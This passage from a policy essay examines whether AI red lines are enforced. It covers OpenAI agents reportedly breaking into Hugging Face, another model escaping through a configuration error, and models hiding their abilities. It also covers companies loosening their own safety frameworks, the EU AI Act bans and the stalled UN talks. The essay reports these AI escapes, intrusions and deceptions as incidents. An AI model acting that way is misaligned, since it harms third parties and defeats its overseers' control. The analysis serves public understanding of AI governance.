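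| Cyberattack | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | The harm may not have been serious enough | Pauses in training, inquiries and a lawsuit |
| Deception | Models can hide abilities when told to, and agents used a hidden message board | Nobody has shown consistent deception | Outside reviews of a few companies |

### The response to the July attack

Developers acted before governments did. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources into safety. Anthropic also paused some of its training for several weeks that summer. More than 1,000 people in the industry signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for a slowdown.

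Politicians reacted after OpenAI and outside investigators published details of the Hugging Face breach in late August. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and called for a pause. On 9 September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation with a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, citing "new, disturbing evidence" (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He called the company's decisions "reckless" and referred to recent warnings that AI could threaten human existence (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Democratic senators sent their own questions (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). At the end of the month several developers signed a voluntary White House accord on safety.

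Meanwhile, another OpenAI model had escaped, using a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company contained it and again paused training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training on 1 October.

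In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to SGGP, the state accuses the company of knowingly testing risky models in an insecure environment, ignoring warning signs and misleading the public about its safety measures.

### Why was the response larger than in 2024?

The response to Hugging Face was much larger than the response to the Fudan paper, although it should have been smaller if each ignored red line weakened the next. But hardly anyone had acted on the Fudan paper, so the next response could not have been much smaller. Nobody can know what would have happened in 2026 if governments had enforced earlier lines, and perhaps they would have stopped such tests altogether.

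The July attack also differed from the Fudan experiment in several ways that could have produced a larger response by themselves. It had a victim, Hugging Face, whose customers' data the agents had accessed. Pan and colleagues let models copy themselves on the researchers' own computers, so nobody had reason to take legal action. California could rely on familiar complaints about careless testing and misleading statements, without having to persuade a court that anyone had crossed a red line. A company can infer very little about whether a state prosecutor will sue from scientists' failure to enforce the Beijing statement, since the enforcer is different.

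The facts were also much clearer and harder to dispute. People who doubted the Fudan result could say that the task was trivial or the definition too loose, but OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into another company.

Anthropic's October warning helps separate these explanations from a general rise in concern about AI. It came only three months after the attack, when politicians and journalists were already worried, and it was about much newer models than those at Fudan. But there was no victim and critics disputed what the experiments showed, so people argued about definitions, much as they had in 2024. One case cannot prove the point, but it suggests that a victim and an admission mattered more than the timing.

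The models' greater capability probably mattered too, though mainly because it made the attack possible. A model that can break into a stranger's computer worries more people than one that can copy files on command. The effect of capability is hard to separate from the effect of the harm, since the Fudan systems were probably too weak to carry out a comparable attack.

The events of 2026 also give some evidence about whether people grow numb to crossed red lines. OpenAI paused training again after its September incident, even though that incident was milder than the July attack. If people had been getting used to such things, the company might have repaired the error and carried on. Senators were already asking questions, so ignoring a second escape would have been riskier than ignoring the first. One well-publicised crossing may therefore have made the next harder to overlook. Manheim's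 fear concerned an attack that kills dozens, and nobody died at Hugging Face, but a numb public should have found stolen test answers easier to dismiss than deaths.

The responses were larger than in 2024, but most required little sacrifice. OpenAI's pause lasted eleven days, and the company had its own reasons to stop its agents entering other people's computers. It decided when to pause, what to repair and when to start again. Signing a letter required even less, and a senator's questions do not by themselves oblige a company to change anything. Stuart Russell told the Los Angeles Times that AI companies had no incentive to solve these problems, and that they would probably solve them quickly if the law held them liable for the harm their products cause. California's lawsuit could give OpenAI such an incentive, because a court would decide what the company had to pay.

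## What have AI companies done when models reached their own thresholds?

AI companies judge for themselves whether a model has reached their capability thresholds. Since 2024, they have sometimes responded as they had promised and sometimes relaxed or redefined the threshold. In other cases, people have disputed whether a model had reached the threshold or what the company had promised to do if it did.

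### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI safety levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level pairs a degree of ability with a set of safeguards. The company placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A later model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it completed half of a list of tasks testing for early signs of self-replication. Whenever the company's ability to build stronger models outran its safeguards, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

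Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that other companies' catastrophically dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. The company said in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, that it was adopting the policy unilaterally and that the promise to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable part.

Anthropic first relaxed its replication threshold in October 2024. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), reaching the threshold would no longer automatically bring in stricter safeguards, only more tests and faster preparation. The company explained that it had set the original threshold while still working out what the threats were, and no longer thought such abilities called for ASL-3. That may have been a sensible correction, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a threshold because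 it was wrong or because it was inconvenient, since the company would give a reason either way.

The same revision widened an exception. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a Centre for the Governance of AI analysis. From October 2024 it could also loosen them if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then press the US government to regulate. This exception was in a footnote, while the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

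### The safeguards of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, as a precaution against novices making chemical or biological weapons. The main addition was a set of classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous ones.

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work on the company's own policy. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the classifiers needed work from many departments with other priorities, and that the company would not have got as far without something very like the policy. This is good evidence that a self-binding commitment can change what a company does, although Karnofsky helped design the idea. He is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

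It is also unclear how much protection the safeguards gave. In a reply to Karnofsky, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, guessed that someone could get past the safeguards of practically any model in about ten hours, far less time than it takes to build a weapon. He said he had spent only about five hours on the question. But his guess is close to AISI's experience, since its specialists needed a little over seven hours to defeat one of the better-protected systems.

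Anthropic's staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. According to Karnofsky, some thought it should stop a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing a model, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others had a lower bar in mind, and he thinks Anthropic probably delivered the security it had promised on that reading.

### Sixteen employees and a threshold

The next threshold concerned AI research. Under the policy then in force, if a model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", the company had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests, so Anthropic could no longer use them to determine whether the model had crossed the threshold.

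Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 staff to decide whether Opus 4.6 had reached the company's threshold. Five of them first gave answers suggesting that it had, and Anthropic asked those five again before concluding that it had not.

The five may well have misread the question, and asking them to clarify was reasonable. But Anthropic went back only to the people whose answers were inconvenient for it, so it could not catch mistakes in the answers that suited it. The staff also worked for the company whose product they were judging, though few outsiders could have known the model as well. These problems don't show that Anthropic reached the wrong answer. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought that by this point the company was mostly relying on arguments it found reasonable instead of on fixed tests.

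### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause. Version 3.0 of the policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and publish a roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments". Security strong enough to stop most state-backed hackers now appears only among the recommendations.

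Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. It defines this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no rival is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until it can match them.

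| Version | If safeguards lag behind a model | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | No excuse, short of an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | Do not train or deploy | May lower its own safeguards, admit the risk and press for regulation |
| February 2026 | Report the risk and explain the decision | May go ahead, after explaining how rivals affected the decision |

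Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to show that the risk was high. Even a long laboratory trial was inconclusive. Governments had also acted more slowly than the company had hoped, and it would later need some safeguards that no company could put in place alone. It cited the think tank RAND, which considers the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

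The company could have technically kept its promise by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. It had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but according to Williams and Freund, it never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards.

Competition was behind these reasons. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused and others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. In 2023 the company had refused to count rivals' models in its own favour, but by 2026 much of its caution depended on how cautious its rivals were.

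#### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and had pushed for the change for about a year. He argues that the old promise made it harder to be honest about risk. If Anthropic had declared that a model had passed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, which would have hurt the company badly and, in his view, done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

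He also describes a grey zone, in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot yet persuade others that it is high. He expects this period to last a long time. A company that paused during it would seem to be raising a false alarm, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. Anthropic's experience with biology supports him. Nine months after activating ASL-3, it still had no compelling evidence that the danger was real.

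Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until a model forced a change, but he thought other companies would then learn that they could scrap such promises as soon as the promises became inconvenient. He preferred to revise the policy beforehand and explain why. He also expects people to achieve more with realistic goals, much as a runner goes faster over five kilometres when trying for a personal best than for a world record.

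Karnofsky's admission about pressure is credible because it doesn't flatter his employer, Anthropic. A company can relieve such pressure by making the consequences of a finding milder or by letting someone else make the finding. Anthropic mostly did the first. It requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the company has cut important information from the public version. Karnofsky argues that hardly anyone has experience with such reviews and that an unreasonable reviewer could do a lot of damage, but he says the company is trying them out anyway.

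#### What the critics say

Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even when it was later tempted to act otherwise. So he regards version 3.0 as a broken promise, even though the policy always said that Anthropic could revise it. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for giving that impression, but says he never saw a voluntary pause as a main goal of such policies.

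Habryka also says he had warned for years that no AI company could protect its models from state-backed hackers, and that employees dismissed his warnings. If he is right, Anthropic could never have kept its promise while competing at the frontier, and had to either change the promise or stop competing.

Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its commitment. But he thinks people had relied on that commitment, and that companies and governments will now find it harder to trust each other. He also rejects Karnofsky's complaint that people treat the old policy as sacred. Nobody fines a company for abandoning a voluntary promise, so public anger is the main penalty. Without it, companies could break such promises freely. Mowshowitz would describe Anthropic's new commitments as intentions.

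Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund at first disliked the change but came to agree with much of it. They think Anthropic had three choices: keep the promise and pause, keep the promise and use the exception in the footnote, or drop the promise and explain why. They think the third was best, because the second would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. They also welcome the Risk Reports, which cover models that Anthropic uses internally but has not released.

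Williams and Freund still worry that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model whose risks it considers unacceptable, because a report admitting the danger will provoke less reaction than a broken promise would have. They are also concerned that the company sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them. And if Anthropic believes that only regulation can solve the problem of competition, they think it should campaign harder for regulation.

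Karnofsky and Mowshowitz agree that Anthropic probably would not have paused, but they disagree about whether a promise can be useful if the company making it is unlikely to keep it. Karnofsky thinks such a promise distorts decisions every day until someone discards it. Mowshowitz thinks the prospect of embarrassment at breaking it was doing some good.

### OpenAI's Critical level

Under the framework OpenAI published in December 2023, the company would score each model low, medium, high or critical on several kinds of risk, before and after adding safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*, 2023).

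In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI promised to release only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, and to continue developing only those that scored high or below. It could therefore build a model with critical abilities if safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to high or below by the time the model got there, and if it had "dependable evidence" that the model would not start critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to. In a worked example, staff forecast that a model will reach critical in cybersecurity within six months, and OpenAI stops training it until safeguards are in place and an outside auditor has confirmed that they work.

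OpenAI repeated both limits on 7 February 2025 in its *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025). Early that year, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the company judged that its deep research system, without safeguards, was "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI replaced the framework in April.

The new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has only two levels, High and Critical. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz acknowledged that the lower levels OpenAI removed had little practical effect, since everyone had agreed that it could release medium-risk models, but he had found them useful for comparing how dangerous different models were. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, so the framework no longer sets a threshold for models that are dangerously good at changing people's minds.

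OpenAI also changed its test for safeguards from a score of medium to whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. They must meet this test before OpenAI releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one. The new test isn't necessarily weaker, but it gives outsiders less to check. A new clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and say publicly what it is doing. It says it would still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

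#### Two High models

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as having reached the company's High capability threshold in biology. It added safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic had done two months earlier.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher gives the view of the Midas Project, a group that campaigns over such commitments. She writes that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI's safety report announced "associated safeguards" in its introduction but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the required standard.

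OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only if a High model could also work independently for long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both read the framework and found no ambiguity. OpenAI may sincerely have meant something other than what it wrote, but it was both interpreting its own rule and judging whether it had broken it. Its reading would also make the safeguards depend on an ability that it had no robust way to measure.

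#### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, the company classified Astra as its first Critical model. It began releasing the model two days later, first to selected organisations and soon afterwards to paying customers. The public version refuses requests for advanced hacking, and OpenAI lets only a small group of testers use the model's full abilities.

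This looks much like the worked example from 2023. OpenAI forecast that a model would cross the threshold, held back some of the work and added protections. The restricted release also fits, because OpenAI had said in 2023 that limiting a model to trusted users might count as a safeguard. Neither version of the framework forbade releasing a Critical model with strong enough safeguards, though someone who knew only that a "Critical" model had been released might think OpenAI had ignored its own red line.

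The safeguards may not have been strong enough for the first version, which would have required them to bring Astra down two levels, to medium. OpenAI would also have needed dependable evidence that the model would not start serious attacks uninvited. That would have been hard to claim weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face on their own initiative, even if those agents ran on other models.

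At the end of September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI upheld a standard for the model's conduct, rather than its ability, even though this meant giving up a planned public release. But senators were already investigating the company, and it had just paused training after another escape, so a release that went wrong would have harmed it far more than a year earlier.

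### Google and xAI

Google had promised new evaluations, the tests meant to show whether a model has reached a threshold, for any update that brought a "material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an improved version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

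When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so that model's evaluations applied. It later said its further tests had shown that the model was safe to launch. A week after releasing the improved Deep Think, Google published a report on a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that the improved Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, people used the new model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor. Google may still have tested the new model privately, and nobody has shown that it had reached a dangerous threshold.

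xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had the clearest line of all. In August 2025 it said it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, which scored 71.9 per cent. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for writing code. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts by itself than when it chats. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent. That may reflect real progress, or xAI may have worked on the score until it was just low enough.

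The precise number made it impossible to deny the score, so the argument moved to which models the rule covered.

| Date | Company | What it did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Downgraded its replication threshold and widened its exception for careless rivals | Line moved |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Dropped its persuasion threshold and added a clause on competitors | Line moved |
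| May 2025 | Anthropic | Activated ASL-3 safeguards | Response made |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Added safeguards for its first High model in biology | Response made |
| August 2025 | xAI | Released a programming model above its limit on lying | Disputed |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Released GPT-5.3-Codex, allegedly without required safeguards | Disputed |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Judged Opus 4.6 below the research threshold after a staff survey | Disputed |
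| 12 February 2026 | Google | Released a much stronger Deep Think without publishing new evaluations | Disputed |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its unilateral promise to pause | Line moved |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Named GPT-6 Astra Critical and released it with restrictions | Response made, by its own judgement |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Response made, under a release standard |

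### What the response costs

Companies have usually kept promises that were cheap to keep. Anthropic says it could implement ASL-3 at reasonable cost, while a pause might have lasted years. A company that cares only about its own interests will respond to a possible crossing when

$$q \times h > k$$

where $q$ is the chance that the model has passed the threshold, $h$ is what the company would lose if it had and nobody had acted, and $k$ is the cost of responding. Suppose, with invented figures, that $q$ is 0.3 and $h$ is 200 million dollars, so the left side is 60 million. The company will pay 20 million for filters, although the model has probably not crossed the line. It won't accept a pause that costs 500 million, and it wouldn't even if it were certain of the crossing.

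This would explain why companies treat uncertain evidence as a reason for precaution in one case and a reason to carry on in another. It also suggests that better tests alone would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, because they change only $q$. Lawsuits, investigations and angry customers raise $h$, which may be why OpenAI gave up more in the summer of 2026 than any company had before.

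The inequality omits that people inside these companies also care about safety for its own sake. Karnofsky's account of the classifiers suggests that a public goal can lead a company to act even when nobody outside would punish it for missing the goal.

### Did one company's change loosen the others' promises?

Safety frameworks spread by imitation at first. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within months of Anthropic's, and by the end of 2025 there were twelve. METR found that nine set conditions for stopping a release and eight for stopping development. Companies that copied these commitments might also copy the retreat from them. Gallagher expects this, and Williams and Freund fear that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

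The dates so far offer little support for the idea that ignoring one red line weakens the next. The disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex, Deep Think and Grok Code Fast 1 all began before version 3.0 came out, so it cannot have caused them. The dates fit better for an earlier change, when Anthropic widened its exception for careless rivals in October 2024 and OpenAI adopted a similar clause six months later. But nobody has shown that OpenAI was following Anthropic, and both faced the same competition.

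That competition could by itself explain most of the retreat, as Yudkowsky's law of continued failure would suggest. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They reasoned that investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate promises that reduce their returns. Their forecast did not depend on an earlier broken promise setting a precedent.

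In the seven months after version 3.0, OpenAI held back some work on Astra and shelved its successor. Karnofsky had written in February that no leading company would slow down significantly because of this kind of policy. The summer's pauses hardly refute him, since they were short and most were prompted by an intrusion. But they do show that OpenAI still acted on its own standards after Anthropic's retreat. A more direct test would be to repeat METR's count to see how many companies still promise to stop.

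### Is it better to withdraw a promise openly?

A company that expects to break a promise can say so beforehand, or it can leave the promise on its website and find a reason it doesn't apply. Suppose a ferry company has promised never to sail in winds above 50 knots. Some passengers will be angry if it announces a new limit of 60, and others will take the train. But if it sails at 55 and argues about where it measured the wind, passengers learn they can't rely on any number it publishes.

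The open change is clearly better than a quiet breach for people who have to make decisions. A legislator who reads version 3.0 knows that Anthropic does not promise to stop unilaterally, while after a quiet breach a legislator may still believe in a safeguard that no longer exists. Karnofsky thinks some may conclude that regulators cannot leave the matter to companies, though he admits that others may dismiss the companies' recommendations as empty talk.

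An open withdrawal can still do more harm to the norm. Milgrom's observation about chain stores suggests that a weakness does more damage when everyone knows that everyone else has seen it than when everyone only suspects it. Each developer may have privately doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. After 24 February 2026, they could all publicly cite the reasons given by the company with the strongest reputation for caution.

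Being open about withdrawing a commitment may protect a company's reputation the first time but help less if the company does it again. Habryka welcomed Karnofsky's frankness and hoped for better relations, but he wrote that Anthropic had failed to set reasonable expectations so many times that it was becoming hard to trust.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Gallagher reports that shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet this requirement, which set out levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, so the company could withdraw them two months later without breaking the law.

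## Have governments drawn AI red lines, and have they enforced them?

California's Senate Bill 53 makes developers follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. The European Union has gone further and banned some practices outright. Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, originally banned eight practices. Companies may not build facial recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet, for example, or use biometric data to infer people's political opinions. Employers may not use AI to read their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the Act as the world's first law to draw red lines for AI, since most others are voluntary.

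### Who enforces Article 5?

A company that breaks one of these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €10 billion, the maximum is €700 million. Even a fine that large will deter few companies if nobody is looking for violations.

For the first year or more, few people were enforcing the bans in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. EU countries had to name their enforcement authorities by 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 the European Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 countries, according to EP Think Tank (2026), the European Parliament's research service. Even the date enforcement could start is unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum says authorities could enforce Article 5 from August 2025, but the Act's detailed rules on enforcement applied only from 2 August 2026.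 WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office also gained powers over banned practices and general-purpose models on that day. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff.

In September 2026, Denmark's digital agency (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* that it had completed its first inspections for banned practices, which covered telemarketing among other industries. On 29 August, the AI Office sent its first formal demands for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring, and also sent demands to more than 30 companies that had not published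 summaries of their training data. None of these demands concerned Article 5. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have fined anyone for a banned practice.

There are at least three possible explanations for the absence of fines. Companies may have obeyed the bans, they may have broken them unnoticed, or authorities may have noticed and let them off. Only the last would be a red line crossed without a response, and there is no public evidence of that. European regulators are also slow. They issued their first penalty under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2025, more than two years after the law began to apply to the largest platforms. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the penalty was €120 million against the social network X. By early December 2026, Article 5 had been in force for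 only 22 months.

Some of the law's supporters already worry that weak enforcement will erode it. In July 2026 researchers and campaigners wrote to the Commission that the law's credibility depended on the Commission's willingness to use penalties. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, said the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). This is also the argument of the chain-store models, where an enforcer avoids trouble later by fighting early. But fighting has become riskier for the EU. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face severe consequences.

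### A ban that followed a scandal

On 2 December 2026 the EU added two practices to its list of banned AI practices. It is now illegal to sell or use an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that makes child sexual abuse material.

The new bans followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot built into X. In January 2026, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material appeared on the platform, the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Mondaq's *Europe's AI Rulebook Is Taking Shape, But The Technology Is Not Waiting* (2026) reports that Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily banned the tool and that French prosecutors searched X's Paris office and summoned its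 senior managers. The EU had the new bans in force within 11 months.

A rule against any model able to produce such images would cover a great many ordinary image generators. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that capability alone does not break the new rules. A provider breaks them in either of two situations:

- It intends the system to make the forbidden material.
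- Users could foreseeably and repeatedly get such material out of the system without significant technical changes, and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse.

Adequate safeguards might include removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. William Fry doubts that a clause in the terms of use would be enough alone. Providers therefore have to consider misuse before releasing a system, much as advocates of capability limits want developers of the most powerful models to do.

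On the first day, the Commission used its powers under the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep "nudification" apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Victims can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves, so detecting violations does not depend entirely on officials. But the Commission's guidelines on how the bans apply are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

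The EU package that contained the new bans also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The rules for uses such as screening job applicants moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. These rules are duties of care, not prohibitions, but companies that had prepared for 2026 learned that the EU can postpone a deadline shortly before it arrives.

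### Most bans cover uses

The Beijing statement's lines on replication, weapons and cyberattack concern what a system can do, but legislators have mostly written another kind of rule. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a working paper from August 2026, counts 127 prohibitions in the laws, bills and official guidance of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions.

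| What the prohibition targets | Number | Legally binding | Names a way of detecting breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A use | 90 | About half | About half |
| A capability | 24 | A fifth | Two-fifths |
| An outcome | 13 | – | – |

None of the 127 sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect. Only one deals with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none with a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The study leaves out military AI, as well as the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. Ordinary criminal law also covers hacking and making nerve gas, with or without AI. But the countries in the study offer very little basis for a treaty on dangerous capabilities.

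Governments can enforce limits on AI capabilities before a model is released, just as inspectors could enforce a ban on selling cars capable of 150 miles an hour before any left the factory. They can enforce a limit on use, like a speed limit, only after someone has broken it. But capability limits need a test and a threshold, and even Anthropic, with full access to its own models, struggled to say whether they had passed its thresholds. Limits on use can also build on existing law. The study found that prohibitions were most common where a country already had suitable criminal or online safety laws, which helps to explain why the EU could ban nudification apps so quickly.

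Governments describe the danger of losing control of AI in different ways. The United Arab Emirates states in its guidelines that AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive humans. The Australian state of New South Wales asks about limits on self-replication and an off switch. India wants people to approve critical actions, and the EU, in its code of practice, tells developers not to proceed in certain circumstances. A company could break one of these provisions without breaking the others.

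The provisions for detecting breaches are also weak. Of the 127 prohibitions, 56 per cent don't specify who would notice a breach, and most of the rest rely on the regulated party to monitor itself or name nobody. Only about eight name an outside monitor. The absolute bans are the weakest, with 27 of the 39 including no way of detecting a breach. The study recorded what the texts specify, not what officials do, and police can investigate a crime even if the statute doesn't tell them how.

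### The deadlines of 2026

Governments have made even less progress together. UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to keep talking. Countries agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations and hoped for a binding deal by the end of that year.

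The talks take place under a convention that 128 countries have ratified, and its decisions require consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. Mother Jones reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States, Israel and Russia objected. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that others might view it less favourably. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained that states had settled for a 14th year of talks.

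Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate outside the convention, as campaigners against landmines did in the 1990s. After consensus talks under the same convention produced only modest limits on mines, the campaigners moved to a separate process led by Canada, and 122 countries signed a complete ban in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but many other countries destroyed their stocks. A similar treaty might create a norm among the countries that joined, while leaving out those with the most advanced autonomous weapons.

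The Global Call for AI Red Lines also wanted an international agreement by the end of 2026. In early December there was no sign of one, or of the UN resolution or ministerial statement its organisers suggested as a first step. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes how the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, disagreed in September, when the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the risks of the most advanced models. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", while China took the opposite position. The two countries did make a narrow deal on handling AI incidents.

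At home, the United States chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that the signatories would "self-police". The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, so it adds little to the promises companies had already made, except that Trump also signed it and might be embarrassed if they broke it.

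On 24 November, three days after the Geneva talks ended, Guterres set another deadline, asking countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

### Is a missed deadline like a crossed line?

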